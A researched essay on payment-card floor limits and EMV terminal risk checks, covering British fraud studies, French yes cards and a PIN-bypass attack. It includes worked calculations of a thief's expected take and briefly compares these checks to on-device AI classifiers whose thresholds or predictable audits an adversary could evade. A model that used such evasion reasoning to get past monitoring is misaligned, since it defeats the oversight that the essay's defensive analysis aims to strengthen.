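# Offline floor limits and online escalation in chip-card payments, and what their record suggests for on-device AI classifiers

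## How card payments are approved, and floor limits before chip cards

If a card payment is at or above the floor limit, the merchant must refer it to the bank that issued the card. The merchant may complete smaller sales without contacting the bank. Floor limits date from the decades of paper vouchers, when merchants made these referrals by telephone. They were later built into chip-card terminals, many of which now have a floor limit of zero.

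An ordinary card payment involves a cardholder, a merchant, an issuer, an acquirer and a card network. The issuer is the bank that gave the cardholder the card and holds the account. The acquirer is the bank or processor that handles the merchant's card payments and sets up its terminals. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, links acquirers to issuers and writes the rules that both follow. The issuer and acquirer can be the same bank, but they are often different. *The Prevention of Cheque and Credit Card Fraud* (Levi, Bissell and Richardson, 1991), a study for the British Home Office (the interior ministry), gives the example of Midland Bank handling payments made with a Barclaycard.

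An imaginary British shop in 1990 has a floor limit of £50, and a customer buys a pullover there for £30. The cashier presses the embossed card against a carbon-paper voucher, the customer signs, and the cashier compares the signature with the one on the back of the card and hands over the pullover. The shop sends the voucher to its acquirer, which pays the shop, less a percentage, and collects the money from the issuer. The issuer adds £30 to the customer's monthly bill. In this paper form of offline approval, the issuer has no say in the sale and learns of it only when the voucher arrives.

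The next customer wants a coat for £80. Before handing it over, the cashier telephones an authorization centre and reads out the card number and the amount. The operator checks whether the issuer has blocked the card and whether the customer has enough credit left, then either gives the cashier an authorization number or refuses. The referral guards against overspending as well as theft. The remaining steps are the same as for the pullover. When a terminal makes this check over a data line, it is called online authorization, and the issuer approves or declines the payment at once.

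### Why shops could decide alone

Merchants approved some card payments themselves because telephoning for authorization was slow and expensive. They had to call authorization centres, according to Federal Reserve History's *Electronic Point-of-Sale Payments*, and as late as 1991 Levi and colleagues put the cost of a call in Britain at about £1. When Levi and colleagues timed some calls themselves, using a cheque guarantee card (a card with which a bank promised to honour its customer's cheques up to a set sum), an answer took five minutes on average and once took nine because a receptionist cut off the first call. One retailer complained of waiting more than an hour and a half for a call back. Of all authorization calls, 95 per cent ended in acceptance.

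The floor limit is named after the sales floor, because it was the most that staff could approve there. For a larger sum they had to ask somebody elsewhere, sometimes upstairs in the same shop. An anonymous contributor to the online discussion *Credit Cards before modems* remembers department stores where the sales clerk sent the credit slip to the credit office by vacuum tube and waited several minutes for the office to check the account and send the slip back.

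A rough calculation shows how such costs lead to a limit. If a referral costs *c*, and a share *p* of payments are frauds that the issuer would catch if asked, then referring a payment of value *v* saves *p* × *v* on average. The referral therefore pays for itself only when *v* exceeds *c*/*p*. Fraud on major British credit cards in 1990 was approaching 0.25 per cent of turnover. With that figure as a stand-in for *p*, and £1 for *c*, the break-even payment is £1 ÷ 0.0025, or £400. If the referral costs 10p, the break-even drops to £40, which largely explains why cheap data lines made low limits affordable. The true break-even was probably higher, because an issuer could not catch fraud on a card that nobody had yet reported, and queues at the till also cost money. On the other hand, the calculation uses the same *p* for every payment, although *p* varied because fraudsters found out where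 the limits lay.

For payments below the limit, the shop's only other source of information was a list of bad cards. *Credit Cards before modems* includes recollections of a book of invalid card numbers beside the till, and of a $25 reward for a cashier who seized a listed card. In Britain, Levi and colleagues found a store-card company that still relied in 1991 on a typed list taped to the side of the till. Issuers updated many of these lists irregularly, and cashiers seldom consulted them. Electronic versions, called hot card files, were only slightly better. Some shops' files for cheque guarantee cards held only 1,000 numbers, and even a file of 8,000 could not hold one week's losses. Fraudsters adapted by waiting to use a stolen card until they believed its number had dropped off the file.

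### Floor limit, no-PIN limit and deferred authorization

The floor limit determines who approves a payment. People often confuse it with the no-PIN limit, the amount below which the customer need not enter a PIN. The no-PIN limit concerns cardholder verification, the check that the person paying is the card's owner, and it can be higher or lower than the floor limit. Someone who taps a card for a £3 coffee enters no PIN, yet the terminal may still send the payment to the issuer. The buyer of the £30 pullover went through a weak identity check, but nobody contacted the issuer. ANZ, an Australian bank, likewise warns merchants in its manual that an authorization does not show that the true cardholder agreed to the payment.

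In deferred authorization, the merchant hands over the goods while the line is down and sends the request to the issuer when the connection returns. The issuer still decides, as it would for any payment above the floor limit, but a refusal now comes after the customer has gone. Deferring a £200 payment therefore doesn't raise a shop's floor limit to £200, because the payment still needs the issuer's approval and the shop risks a refusal.

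### Who paid for a bad decision

In the voucher era, the floor limit also helped determine who bore the loss on a bad sale. According to Cryptosmith's *Pragmatic Security*, a history of the Visa card, an issuer did not have to honour a sale if it was above the limit and the merchant had not called for approval, if the card had expired, or if the issuer had circulated the card's number as cancelled. The issuer bore the loss if the sale was below the limit and the card was not on the cancelled list. A contributor to *Credit Cards before modems* who took cards for a petrol company remembers that the company likewise paid for bad cards under the limit, while the station paid for those over it if staff had not phoned for approval.

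This gave merchants a good reason to telephone about large sales but very little reason to worry about small ones. Acquirers negotiated floor limits with merchants, while issuers bore most of the losses from fraud below those limits. Levi and colleagues describe how, after a 1988 report by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the British competition authority, merchants could get higher limits by moving to another acquirer or threatening to. Acquirers also wanted fewer authorization calls, because they paid for the staff time and telephone charges. Levi and colleagues thought floor limits affected fraud enough that competition authorities should take them into account.

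### Fraud just below the limit

The simplest way to exploit a known floor limit was to keep each sale below it. Cryptosmith recounts that in the early days of the Visa card, the culprits were often merchants who made up sales small enough to need no authorization. Levi and colleagues found the same practice in Britain thirty years after the first cards had appeared in America. They report that the usual sign of a dishonest merchant was that all of the disputed sales fell just below the shop's floor limit. Staff also sold the figure to fraudsters. A man who had managed stores in central London told the researchers that credit card fraudsters regularly approached him and offered to split the profits. If an acquirer suspected a shop, it could set the shop's limit to zero, so that every sale required a call. This was a milder penalty than expelling the shop from the scheme.

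The study's best figure for how strongly fraud clustered below a limit comes from cheques. Most cheque guarantee cards covered £50, and about 90 per cent of frauds in shops involved cheques for between £40 and £50. The study applies similar logic to floor limits on credit cards, which is plausible, but it gives no matching count for cards. A guarantee limit also differs from a floor limit because a shop had no promise of payment above it, which gave thieves a second reason to stay within it. The figure shows that fraudsters aim at a threshold they know, but it does not measure how many of them aimed at floor limits.

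Another weakness of a floor limit is that it caps the size of each payment but not the number of payments. For the study, Barclaycard surveyed 200 customers who had lost cards in the autumn of 1990 and supplied their account records. Thieves had used 57 per cent of the cards. The misused cards averaged 11.5 fraudulent transactions and £513 of losses each, or about £45 a transaction, and six cards had more than fifty transactions each. Exposure, the most that can be lost through local decisions before the issuer is consulted, is thus the limit multiplied by the number of payments a thief can make in that time, and with paper vouchers nothing kept count of those payments.

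Some shops had begun to deal with both weaknesses. One large retailer logged the use of its charge cards and of debit cards on a computer in each store, and staff had to call for approval once a card passed a set number of uses or total value. The company knew of only two cards that had got past this check. Newer electronic tills could send every *n*th sale below the floor limit for checking, with or without the cashier's knowledge, or all sales in a band such as £40 to £50. Designers of chip terminals later built counting and random selection into the standard. Levi and colleagues also wanted acquirers to be able to vary floor limits remotely, so that neither fraudsters nor shop staff could predict which amounts would go unchecked.

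The authors also tested how well cashiers checked signatures by signing for their own purchases with altered signatures for six months. In many transactions, especially in restaurants, the cashier hardly looked. They also visited six stores that had taken part in a fraud-awareness campaign, using a card whose signature had almost worn away. Nobody telephoned the helpline, and staff who mentioned the worn signature suggested that the customer sign again on top of it. From hundreds of interviews with sales assistants, the authors concluded that much of the success in catching credit card fraudsters came from the calls above the floor limit. The calls helped partly by providing information and partly because they were compulsory, so cashiers did not have to choose to challenge a customer.

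### What happened when British banks cut the limits

British banks acted on the 1991 study. According to *Preventing plastic card fraud in the UK* (Webb, 1996), they made lower floor limits their main measure in shops because asking staff to identify thieves, for example from a photograph on the card, could expose staff to violence. Webb put the share of card transactions needing authorization at about 10 to 12 per cent before 1992 and 35 per cent by 1995. Levi and colleagues had put the earlier British share at 17 per cent, compared with some 80 per cent in the United States. Losses at the point of sale fell by 49 per cent between 1991 and 1994.

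Levi and Handley (1998), in *Prevention of Plastic Card Fraud*, a follow-up for the Home Office, carried the figures to 1996.

| Britain | 1991 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of card transactions needing authorization | 10% | 45% |
| Fraud at shops | £124.1m | £60m |
| Fraud on cards that never reached the customer | £32.9m | £10m |
| Share of frauds after the card was reported lost or stolen | 70% | 40% |
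| All plastic card fraud | £165.6m | £97.1m |

Shop fraud fell by just over half even though card spending grew. Levi and Handley judge that recording practices and the underlying rates of burglary and car theft do not explain much of the fall. It is harder to tell how much of it was due to the floor limits, because the industry made many other changes in the same years. It set up a national hot card file, sent more stolen-card data to shops electronically, delivered cards by courier to risky addresses, checked merchants against lists of those already expelled, improved its models of customers' spending, and ran a publicity campaign called Card Watch. Levi and Handley attribute the fall in shop fraud to the combined effect of the measures taken where cards are used.

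Thieves use stolen cards in shops, so safer delivery must have reduced shop fraud as well as postal theft. But fraud on undelivered cards fell by £22.9 million, while shop fraud fell by £64.1 million. Even if all the fraud on undelivered cards had taken place in British shops, safer delivery would account for little more than a third of the fall in shop fraud.

The share of frauds that came after a report of loss is more informative. The percentages are not given for shops specifically, but if they hold there, fraud on cards already reported fell from about £87 million to £24 million, while fraud on cards not yet reported barely changed, from £37 million to £36 million. This is the pattern to expect if referrals and hot card files caused most of the fall, because both depend on somebody having reported the card. The figures cannot separate the effect of referrals from that of hot card files.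 A comparison of similar shops with and without lower limits might have done so, but the evidence consists of national totals.

Levi and Handley also estimate that the whole programme saved £748.6 million from 1992 to 1996. This estimate deserves less weight because they assumed that without the measures fraud would have stayed at its 1991 level of 0.38 per cent of non-cash turnover, and 1991 was a very bad year. The earlier study put the ratio for credit cards at about 0.13 per cent in 1987. The two ratios may not cover quite the same cards, but fraud had plainly been much lower a few years before 1991, so some of the later improvement might have happened without the measures.

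The improvement in total losses did not last either. *Criminal Justice and the Future of Payment Card Fraud* (Levi and Handley, 2002) reports that losses began to rise again after 1995 and approached £300 million in 2000. It still credits the fall of the early 1990s largely to online authorization, hot card files and other measures. In 2000, fraud on lost and stolen cards remained a fifth below its 1991 level, but fraud on counterfeit cards had grown more than twenty-two-fold. Online authorization, as shops then used it, did little to stop a good copy because it depended on what the issuer knew. The real owner still had the card and had reported nothing, so the issuer saw an account in good order and approved the payment.

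### The comparison with on-device classifiers

An on-device classifier is a model on a user's phone or computer that labels content or events, such as by marking a text message as a likely scam. In some systems, it classifies clear cases itself and sends doubtful ones to a stronger model on a server. It is then in a similar position to a cashier handling a sale below the floor limit. Local decisions are quick and cheap, but they rely on information that may be out of date, and an adversary can look for the threshold and stay under it. The comparison raises the question of how much should be decided locally.

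## The three tests a chip terminal runs on a small payment

Before a chip terminal approves a payment offline, it runs up to three tests, known as terminal risk management in the EMV standard for chip cards. It compares the amount with the floor limit, picks some payments below that limit at random to send online, and counts the card's payments since the card last went online. The counting and random selection refine checks that some British shops already had in 1991.

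### Why the card networks wrote a standard

EMV stands for Europay (now part of Mastercard), Mastercard and Visa, the three payment companies that wrote the standard. In the 1990s, card businesses in several countries turned to microchips to fight rising fraud, because chips are hard to counterfeit. According to EMVCo's *Why EMV®?*, they designed the technology for domestic payments, which caused problems when customers took their cards abroad. The three companies wrote common specifications so that a chip card from one country would work in another country's terminals and shops everywhere would have the same protection against fraud.

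EMVCo (2024) traces the name EMV to a 1996 specification, EMV '96. In *How EMV has grown beyond the chip on a card*, Heun dates the first chip-card standard to 1995. Both dates can be right if an earlier version came out under another name. In 1999 the networks created EMVCo, which has maintained the standard since.

By the end of 2025, more than 15.6 billion EMV cards were in circulation, and over 97 per cent of card-present payments used EMV chip technology, according to EMVCo (2026). These figures don't show how often terminals run the three tests, because a terminal that sends every payment online can skip them.

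The rules for the tests are in section 10.6 of EMVCo's *EMV® Integrated Circuit Card Specifications for Payment Systems Book 3* (2022), version 4.4 of the standard. EMVCo has since amended Book 3 by bulletin, but in 2026 it was still approving terminals against a test plan numbered 4.4. It has also begun to retire old features of contact chip cards. *Message from the Chair of the EMVCo Board of Managers* (Chakrabarty, 2025) lists the first of these, including unencrypted PINs at unattended machines and some unused data fields, but does not list any of the three tests.

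### When the terminal runs the tests

According to EMVCo, terminal risk management ensures that the issuer approves high-value payments and that every chip card goes online from time to time, because a terminal may be unable to detect some threats offline. The terminal can run the tests any time after reading the card's data and before first asking the card for an application cryptogram, the card's coded answer to the payment.

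When a payment fails one of the tests, the terminal sets a bit to 1 in the terminal verification results (TVR), a five-byte record of the checks on that payment. The tests themselves don't approve or refuse the payment. Settings chosen by the issuer and acquirer determine how the terminal responds to the failure.

Each card carries a bit that indicates whether the terminal should perform risk management, but the terminal must perform it regardless. Otherwise a forger could exempt a card from the tests by changing that bit. Exemptions depend on the terminal instead. A terminal that always goes online need not run any of the tests, and one that never goes online need not select payments at random, because it can't send them online. Visa's *Transaction Acceptance Device Guide* (2020) makes floor limit checks and random selection compulsory on terminals that can work both online and offline,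 and exempts those with a floor limit of zero.

Cashiers in the voucher era were supposed to consult a list of stolen cards, but for chip terminals such a list is optional. *Terminal risk management*, an explanation of this step by the card-reader manufacturer ID TECH, includes a check against a hot card list. EMVCo reserves a TVR bit for cards on such a list but does not require terminals to hold the list. Visa allows merchants and acquirers to use that bit only if they have a formal arrangement with the issuers concerned.

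### The floor limit and split sales

The terminal flags any payment at or above the floor limit. If the limit is 50, it flags a purchase of 50 but not one of 49.99. The flag's official name, "Transaction exceeds floor limit", is therefore slightly wrong. With a limit of zero, every purchase gets the flag.

A customer buying a coat for 80 could try to avoid the floor limit by making two payments of 40. To catch split sales, a terminal may keep a log of the payments it has approved, with at least the card number and amount of each. If the customer uses the same card again, the terminal adds the new amount to the logged amount and compares the total with the floor limit. The second payment of 40 brings the total to 80, so the terminal flags it. EMVCo leaves the log's size and upkeep to others, but notes that a few entries may be enough.

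The log check is limited because the terminal adds only the card's most recent entry to the current purchase. Someone who makes five purchases of 24.99 at the same terminal spends 124.95, but the terminal never calculates a total above 49.98. In effect, the rule is that any two consecutive purchases with one card at one terminal must total less than the floor limit. A thief can also use another till, where the log has no entry for the card.

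Visa advises that a terminal should be able to hold four floor limits, for domestic and international payments with and without the chip, because countries may set different limits for each. A country might allow offline approval for chip payments but send all magnetic-stripe payments online, because a terminal can test whether a chip is genuine, while a magnetic stripe is easy to copy. If the terminal cannot read a chip and uses the stripe instead, the payment must go online whatever its amount. Otherwise a thief could damage the chip to avoid the checks on it.

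Merchants can still act on suspicion, as cashiers could in the voucher era. Visa allows them a function for forcing a payment online, for example when a customer behaves oddly, and the TVR has a separate bit for it. A merchant who wants to send a whole category of sales online should instead have the terminal set the floor limit flag for those sales.

### Random transaction selection

For a payment below the floor limit, the terminal draws a random whole number from 1 to 99 and compares it with a target percentage. If the number is equal to the target or lower, the terminal flags the payment for referral. The card network sets three values that determine the target:

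- the target percentage (*T*), from 0 to 99, which applies to the smallest payments
- the threshold (*H*), which is zero or more but below the floor limit, and above which the target begins to rise
- the maximum target percentage (*M*), at least as high as *T* and no higher than 99, which the target approaches just below the floor limit

If the amount *v* is below the threshold, the target is simply *T*. If *v* is at or above the threshold but below the floor limit *L*, the terminal uses this formula:

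target for the payment = *T* + (*M* − *T*) × (*v* − *H*) ÷ (*L* − *H*)

The fraction at the end measures how far the amount lies between the threshold and the floor limit, from 0 at the threshold to nearly 1 just below the limit. Suppose the floor limit is 50, the threshold is 20, the target is 10% and the maximum is 60%. A purchase of 35 is halfway between 20 and 50, so its target is halfway between 10% and 60%, or 35%. A purchase of 5, which is below the threshold, has a target of 10%, and a purchase of 49.99 has a target of almost 60%.

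The true chances of selection are slightly higher than the target percentages because the terminal draws from 99 numbers, not 100. With a target of 10%, it selects 10 payments in 99, or 10.1%, and with a target of 99%, it selects every payment.

The rising target addresses fraudsters' tendency to stay just below a limit they know, as they did with British cheque guarantee cards. If chip-card fraud clusters in the same way, it makes sense to check a larger share of payments near the limit and a smaller share of the small ones, which are mostly legitimate and where each fraud costs less.

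Programmers seem to have found the random selection rule hard to implement. Version 4.4 of EMVCo's Book 3 includes an earlier bulletin clarifying it, and Nets, a Danish payment processor, lists a change it made to its terminal software to comply with that bulletin.

### Velocity checking

Velocity checking uses data stored on the card, so it works at any terminal, whereas the split-sale log stays in one terminal. The chip stores an application transaction counter, which rises by one with each transaction, and a last online register, which holds the counter's value from the last transaction the card completed online. The terminal subtracts the register from the counter to find how many transactions the card has started since then, including the current one.

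The issuer also stores two limits on the card. The terminal flags the payment if the difference is greater than the lower limit, and sets a second flag if it is also greater than the upper limit.

Suppose the lower limit is 5, the upper limit is 8, and the card's counter was at 40 when it last went online. The next five payments take the counter to 45 and raise no velocity flag. The sixth takes it to 46, and the terminal flags it because the difference from 40 is now 6, which exceeds the lower limit. If the terminal cannot connect, such as on a ferry, it may still approve that payment and the next two offline. When the counter reaches 49, the difference of 9 exceeds the upper limit too. EMVCo expects that issuers may then want the terminal to refuse any payment it cannot send online.

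The count restarts after the issuer approves a payment online, but only if issuer authentication succeeds. In this check, the card uses a code in the reply to confirm that the reply came from its issuer. Without this check, a thief could send the card a false approval and get a fresh allowance of offline payments.

If the card lacks either the lower or the upper limit, the terminal skips velocity checking, on the assumption that the issuer did not ask for it. But if the card has both limits and does not return one of the counters, the terminal sets both flags, as though the card had exceeded both limits. It does the same if the counter is not higher than the register, which should not happen on a working card because the current payment has already raised the counter.

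If the register is zero, the card has never gone online, and the terminal sets a "New card" flag. An issuer could use this flag to have a card's first payment referred, and could then refuse the card if the customer had not yet confirmed receiving it.

### How much a thief can expect to take

The example with a floor limit of 50, a threshold of 20, a target of 10% and a maximum of 60% shows how the tests work together. A thief with a stolen card makes purchases of the same price until a terminal refers one. The thief uses a new terminal each time, so no log links the purchases, and the first referral always ends the fraud.

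If each purchase costs 19.99, the target is 10%, so 10 of the 99 possible numbers cause a referral and 89 do not. On average, the thief makes 89 ÷ 10 = 8.9 successful purchases before the first referral and takes 8.9 × 19.99, or about 178. If each purchase costs 35, 35 numbers cause a referral and 64 do not, so the average take is 64 ÷ 35 × 35, or 64. At 49.99, the target is 59.98%, so the numbers from 1 to 59 cause a referral and the other 40 do not. The average take is then 40 ÷ 59 × 49.99, or about 34.

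Velocity checking with a lower limit of five reduces these amounts. If *q* is the chance that a purchase escapes random selection, the expected number of successful purchases is *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + *q*⁴ + *q*⁵, because the third purchase, for example, succeeds only if all of the first three escape. For purchases of 19.99, *q* is 89/99, the sum is about 3.67, and the thief's expected take is about 73.

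| Price of each purchase | Numbers that cause a referral | Expected take, random selection only | Expected take, at most five offline approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.99 | 1 to 10 | 178 | 73 |
| 35.00 | 1 to 35 | 64 | 57 |
| 49.99 | 1 to 59 | 34 | 34 |

The rising target makes purchases near the floor limit so risky that the thief earns most from smaller ones, priced around the threshold. The exact optimum is 20.59, with an expected take of 183, because the target at that price, 10.98%, still selects only the numbers from 1 to 10. If the target stayed at 10% up to the floor limit, purchases of 49.99 would yield about 445 without a velocity limit and 184 with one.

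The threshold is therefore worth keeping secret. A thief who knows only the floor limit and buys just below it can expect 34, while one who also knows the threshold can expect 178, or 73 if the card allows only five offline approvals. With these settings, a fraudster would have more reason to bribe store staff for the threshold than for the floor limit.

### How far the assumptions matter

If the thief stays at one terminal that keeps a split-sale log, the expected take from purchases of 35 falls from 64 to about 23, because the second purchase brings the total to 70 and the terminal always flags it. For purchases of 49.99, the expected take falls to about 20. The log makes no difference to purchases of 19.99, the thief's most profitable plan, because two of them total only 39.98.

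The calculation with five approvals also assumes that the card has just been online. If its owner had made three offline purchases since then, the thief would have only two offline approvals left, and the expected take from purchases of 19.99 would fall from 73 to about 34.

The most important assumption, that a referral always ends the fraud, is too favourable to the issuer. An issuer with no reason to suspect the card, for example because nobody has yet reported it stolen, will approve the referred payment. If the issuer refuses half of the thief's referred payments and approves the rest, the expected takes without a velocity limit rise to about 376, 163 and 118, more than double at every price. Velocity checking would also help less, because every authenticated approval restarts the count. The results in the table are therefore best read as the loss before the issuer first has a chance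 to refuse, not the total loss on a stolen card.

Thieves might also try to avoid a referral after it had begun. If a customer removes the card before the transaction is complete, Visa directs the terminal to end it and start a new one, with a new random draw. A thief who saw the terminal connecting could pull the card out and try again elsewhere. This would carry some risk, because the request might already have reached the issuer, and the card's transaction counter would have gone up anyway.

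### What each test misses alone

A floor limit alone does not cap the number of purchases. With the limit of 50, a thief could make fifty purchases of 49.99, almost 2,500 in all, without a referral.

Random selection alone keeps the average loss down but doesn't limit the total a thief can take. At a 10 per cent target, about 12 per cent of thieves would make at least twenty purchases before their first referral. Velocity checking limits the number of purchases but not their value, and it doesn't stop a thief's first few. With a floor limit of 50 and five approvals allowed, a thief can take at most 5 × 49.99, or 249.95, offline. Adding random selection reduces the chance of reaching that total to about 1 per cent. A thief who makes purchases of 19.99 has a 59 per cent chance of getting all five through, but they total only 99.95.

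Velocity checking also depends on data from the card. Someone who makes a fake card can leave out the lower and upper limits so that the terminal skips the test, or program the counters to show that the card has just been online. Unless the terminal exposes the fake by checking the card's digital signatures, the card could make purchases below the floor limit forever without raising a velocity flag. Visa gives this as the reason for random selection, which protects against fraudulent cards "designed to operate exclusively offline". The terminal generates the random number itself, so nothing on the card can change the odds of selection. An online referral then lets the issuer check the card's cryptogram, which a forger cannot calculate without the card's secret key.

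The maximum loss of 249.95 therefore holds for a genuine card in the wrong hands but not for a counterfeit. If a counterfeit gets past the signature check, random selection is the only one of the three tests that can flag a purchase below the floor limit, unless a split-sale log catches consecutive purchases. The first column of results in the table applies to this case.

### Settings in real terminals

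The published rules give ranges for the settings but not the values that card networks use. EMVCo leaves the values to the networks, and Visa's public guide refers readers back to the EMV specifications for how to set them. Terminal manufacturers' manuals give more detail on where the values go. Verifone's lists separate fields for the floor limit, threshold, target and maximum, and repeats the ranges from Book 3. An acquirer can therefore load different values for each card network.

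The *NEO 2 Interface Developer's Guide*, a manual for ID TECH's card readers, gives default values for payments on Interac, the Canadian debit network: a target of 10%, a maximum of 50% and a threshold of 50.00. The threshold is valid only if the floor limit is above 50. With these defaults, purchases of 49.99 would have a target of only 10%, and a thief could expect to take about 445 before the first referral, or 184 with a limit of five offline approvals.

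These defaults are weak evidence of what shops use. The same list has zeros for all of the acquirer's action codes, which determine how the terminal responds to flags. EMVCo strongly recommends against leaving them all at zero, so the manufacturer probably meant the list as a starting point for acquirers to change. The list does show that 10% is a realistic target to use in an example.

Whoever chooses the values has to weigh fraud against the inconvenience and lost sales from referring honest customers. In the worked example, raising the target from 10% to 20% would cut a thief's expected take from 178 to about 79 on purchases of 19.99, but terminals would refer twice as many of the smallest payments. Lowering the threshold from 20 to zero instead would make the target rise from the smallest amounts. A thief's best plan would then be purchases of about 21, with an expected take of about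 48, but an honest customer spending 15 would face a referral about 25% of the time instead of 10%. Such a change does little harm where the line is fast and cheap, but it could cause queues and lost sales where calls are slow or the connection often fails.

### Why the random numbers must be unpredictable

All of these results assume that the thief cannot tell which payments the terminal will select. A terminal that refers exactly every tenth payment refers about the same share as one with a 10% target, but a cashier working with a thief can count the sales and put the stolen card through when no referral is due. The same problem arises if a terminal's random number generator restarts from the same value each morning, because the pattern of referrals repeats and somebody who has recorded it can use it the next day.

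If thieves could predict every draw, random selection would give no protection. They could wait for numbers above 59, make five purchases of 49.99 and take the full 249.95, compared with an expected 34 when the draws are unpredictable. The shop would still pay for as many referrals of honest customers as before. Random audits of what an AI classifier lets through would have the same weakness if an adversary could predict them.

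The failure would also be hard to notice from the referral rate. A generator that repeatedly counts from 1 to 99 produces each number equally often, so a terminal using it would refer about the right share of payments over a month. Testers would have to check the order of the numbers as well as their frequency. Section 10.6 of Book 3 specifies the range of the random number but no method of generating it, so the strength of the test depends on how well the manufacturer builds the generator.

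## Fraud with cloned and altered chip cards, 1998 to 2015

A counterfeit card can report false counts, so terminals check for counterfeits using offline data authentication, which verifies digital signatures without a connection. For years, many banks issued cards whose signature a forger could copy. The issuer could detect these copies if the terminal sent the payment online. Online checks did not detect a later fraud, in which thieves used genuine stolen cards without knowing the PIN.

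### What a terminal can check without the issuer

A chip card provides a digital signature as proof for the terminal and an application cryptogram as proof for the issuer. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the card and the issuer have the secret key behind the cryptogram, so a terminal cannot tell a correct cryptogram from random digits. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on card payments (Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues, 2025), describes the risk to the merchant when a terminal approves a payment offline. The issuer sees the cryptogram only later and may then decline the payment.

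*The EMV Standard* (Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo, 2020) describes three methods of offline data authentication. In one of them, static data authentication, the issuer signs the card's fixed data, such as the card number and expiry date. The terminal checks this signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to a key it already holds. The check detects any change to the signed data, but a forger can pass it by copying the data and signature unchanged to another card, because it doesn't establish that the card is the one the issuer sent out.

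In dynamic data authentication, the card has its own private key. The terminal sends the card a new random number, and the card signs it together with a new number of its own. A recorded signature cannot be reused because the terminal's number changes each time. A clone made from the card's readable data cannot sign the new number because that data does not include the private key.

With combined data authentication, the card also signs the payment details and, in Mastercard's version, the cryptogram. A dynamic signature alone proves that a genuine card is present, but somebody could still alter the card's later answer on its way to the terminal. With the combined method, the altered answer would no longer match the signature.

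### Why a copied card worked only offline

A yes card is a counterfeit chip card that carries a copied static signature and accepts any PIN. It passes the PIN check because the terminal relies on the card to compare the PIN, and a counterfeit can always reply that the PIN is correct.

Suppose someone uses a yes card to buy a pullover for 30 in a shop with a floor limit of 50. The signature on the card's data is valid, the card accepts the PIN, the amount is below the limit, and the counters show a recent online payment. The terminal therefore accepts the payment offline unless it randomly selects it for an online check. The card can't calculate a correct cryptogram, but the terminal can't detect that. The issuer finds the error only when the record of the sale arrives, after the buyer has left with the pullover. If the terminal had gone online, the issuer could have refused the payment at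 the till.

*Chip and PIN is Broken*, by Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, reports that British banks issued only static cards until 2009, but that issuers could normally detect yes cards because most British terminals were permanently online. The weakness mattered more in countries such as France, where terminals approved many payments offline.

### Serge Humpich and the French yes cards

France moved its bank cards to chips from 1993, before the EMV standard. The cards' authentication data depended on an RSA key, which is safe only if it is too long for anyone to work out the secret part from the public part. The French key was too short. Banque Magazine (2001) gives its length as 312 bits, while a question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, refers to 320-bit cards and describes the system as having failed to keep pace with computers.

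Serge Humpich, a computer engineer, found the secret key, a more serious breach than copying a card because anyone who has it can sign invented data. In 1998 he used forged cards to buy Paris metro tickets from a machine. According to The Irish Times' *Hacker reveals blind spot in bank system*, terminals accepted his card with any four-digit code. In the newspaper's view, the French bank card group would have noticed unexplained accounting errors but would have struggled to trace them.

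A court gave Humpich a ten-month suspended prison sentence for counterfeiting five cards, using them, and gaining fraudulent access to a data system. *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution (n° 2397)* (Brard, 2000), a report to parliament, dates the conviction to January 2000, but the press reports listed in the encyclopaedia article *Serge Humpich* are from 25 and 26 February, so late February is more likely. An appeal court had upheld the conviction by December.

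In March 2000 someone anonymously published one of the card system's keys on a research institute's website. The head of the government's information security service said people had long known of the weakness and that the mechanism was ten to fifteen years old. The card group defended the system's safety while announcing a plan to spend 300 million francs strengthening it. Brard observed that this message was confusing for the public.

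At first there was no sign that criminals had followed Humpich. In its answer in the Assemblée nationale, the government called the fraud theoretical because the card group had found no fake cards. As late as July 2001, Brard (2001) wrote in *Rapport d'information sur la sécurité des cartes bancaires* that the yes card had not yet been used in practice.

That changed within a few years. During the parliament elected in 2002, Brard told the finance minister in *Question écrite n° 84829* that dishonest customers were increasingly using yes cards at video rental machines. The machine dispensed the cassette, but the owner received no payment. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government accepted that some merchants had lost money to yes cards and attributed the losses to the weaker authentication of first-generation cards.

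Reliable totals for these losses are hard to find. The card group's figures in 2000 counted only losses borne by banks, so they would have left out a video shop's unpaid rentals.

In its answer, the government also said that EMV prevented yes cards by requiring a personal code. This explanation is incomplete, because a yes card accepts any code and a forger could copy a static EMV card too. Dynamic authentication prevents this kind of forgery, and the French card group announced that it had certified new chips powerful enough to perform it.

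A Banque de France official interviewed in Revue Banque's *La sécurité permet de développer les services* (2009) said that the yes card had disappeared from France by November 2009. He credited the anti-counterfeiting measures that the central bank had requested, but he had an interest in their success and did not separate the effect of dynamic authentication from that of the other measures. Still, fraud at French shops and machines had fallen to €44.5 million in 2008, or 0.015 per cent of payments there, the lowest level yet recorded.

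Other countries adopted dynamic cards at different speeds. Revue Banque reports that German banks had issued about 62 million EMV debit cards by the end of 2004 and had chosen the dynamic type. Some British banks began to issue dynamic cards only in 2009.

### A genuine card and a wrong PIN

Dynamic authentication did not fix a separate weakness in the PIN check. In British shops, the terminal passed the customer's PIN to the card, which compared it with the stored PIN and replied that it was right or wrong. Nothing authenticated this reply. In 2010, Murdoch and three colleagues at the University of Cambridge showed that a device between the card and the terminal could send the reply "PIN correct" without the card receiving a PIN.

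The terminal's record then showed that the customer had entered the right PIN, while the card's record showed no PIN check, as if the customer had signed. The terminal sent its verification results (the TVR) to the card, but the part on cardholder verification mainly lists failures, such as a missing PIN or too many attempts. The terminal had recorded no failure, so that part contained only zeros, which were consistent with both records.

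The issuer received the TVR too, along with card data that often showed whether the card had checked a PIN. The terminal could not use this data because the format was meant for the issuer. The issuer could read it, but a payment without a PIN check was not suspicious in itself, since some terminals could not take a PIN.

The issuer's usual checks therefore all gave the same results as for an honest payment. The cryptogram was correct because the genuine card had calculated it. If the owner had not yet reported the theft and the account had enough money, the issuer had no reason to refuse.

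| Check | Copy of a static card | Stolen card with a false PIN reply |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal checks the issuer's signature on fixed data | Passes | Passes |
| Terminal checks the card's signature on fresh data | Fails | Passes |
| Issuer checks the cryptogram | Fails | Passes |
| Issuer compares the card's and terminal's records of the PIN check | Little use, because a fake card can report anything | Fails |

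Murdoch and colleagues tested the weakness on live terminals at three merchants' sites, with the consent of the merchants and cardholders. They entered a wrong PIN and paid with cards from every major British bank and some foreign banks. Money left the accounts, and the records falsely showed that the PIN had been verified. One published log records an online payment, so the issuer could have refused it.

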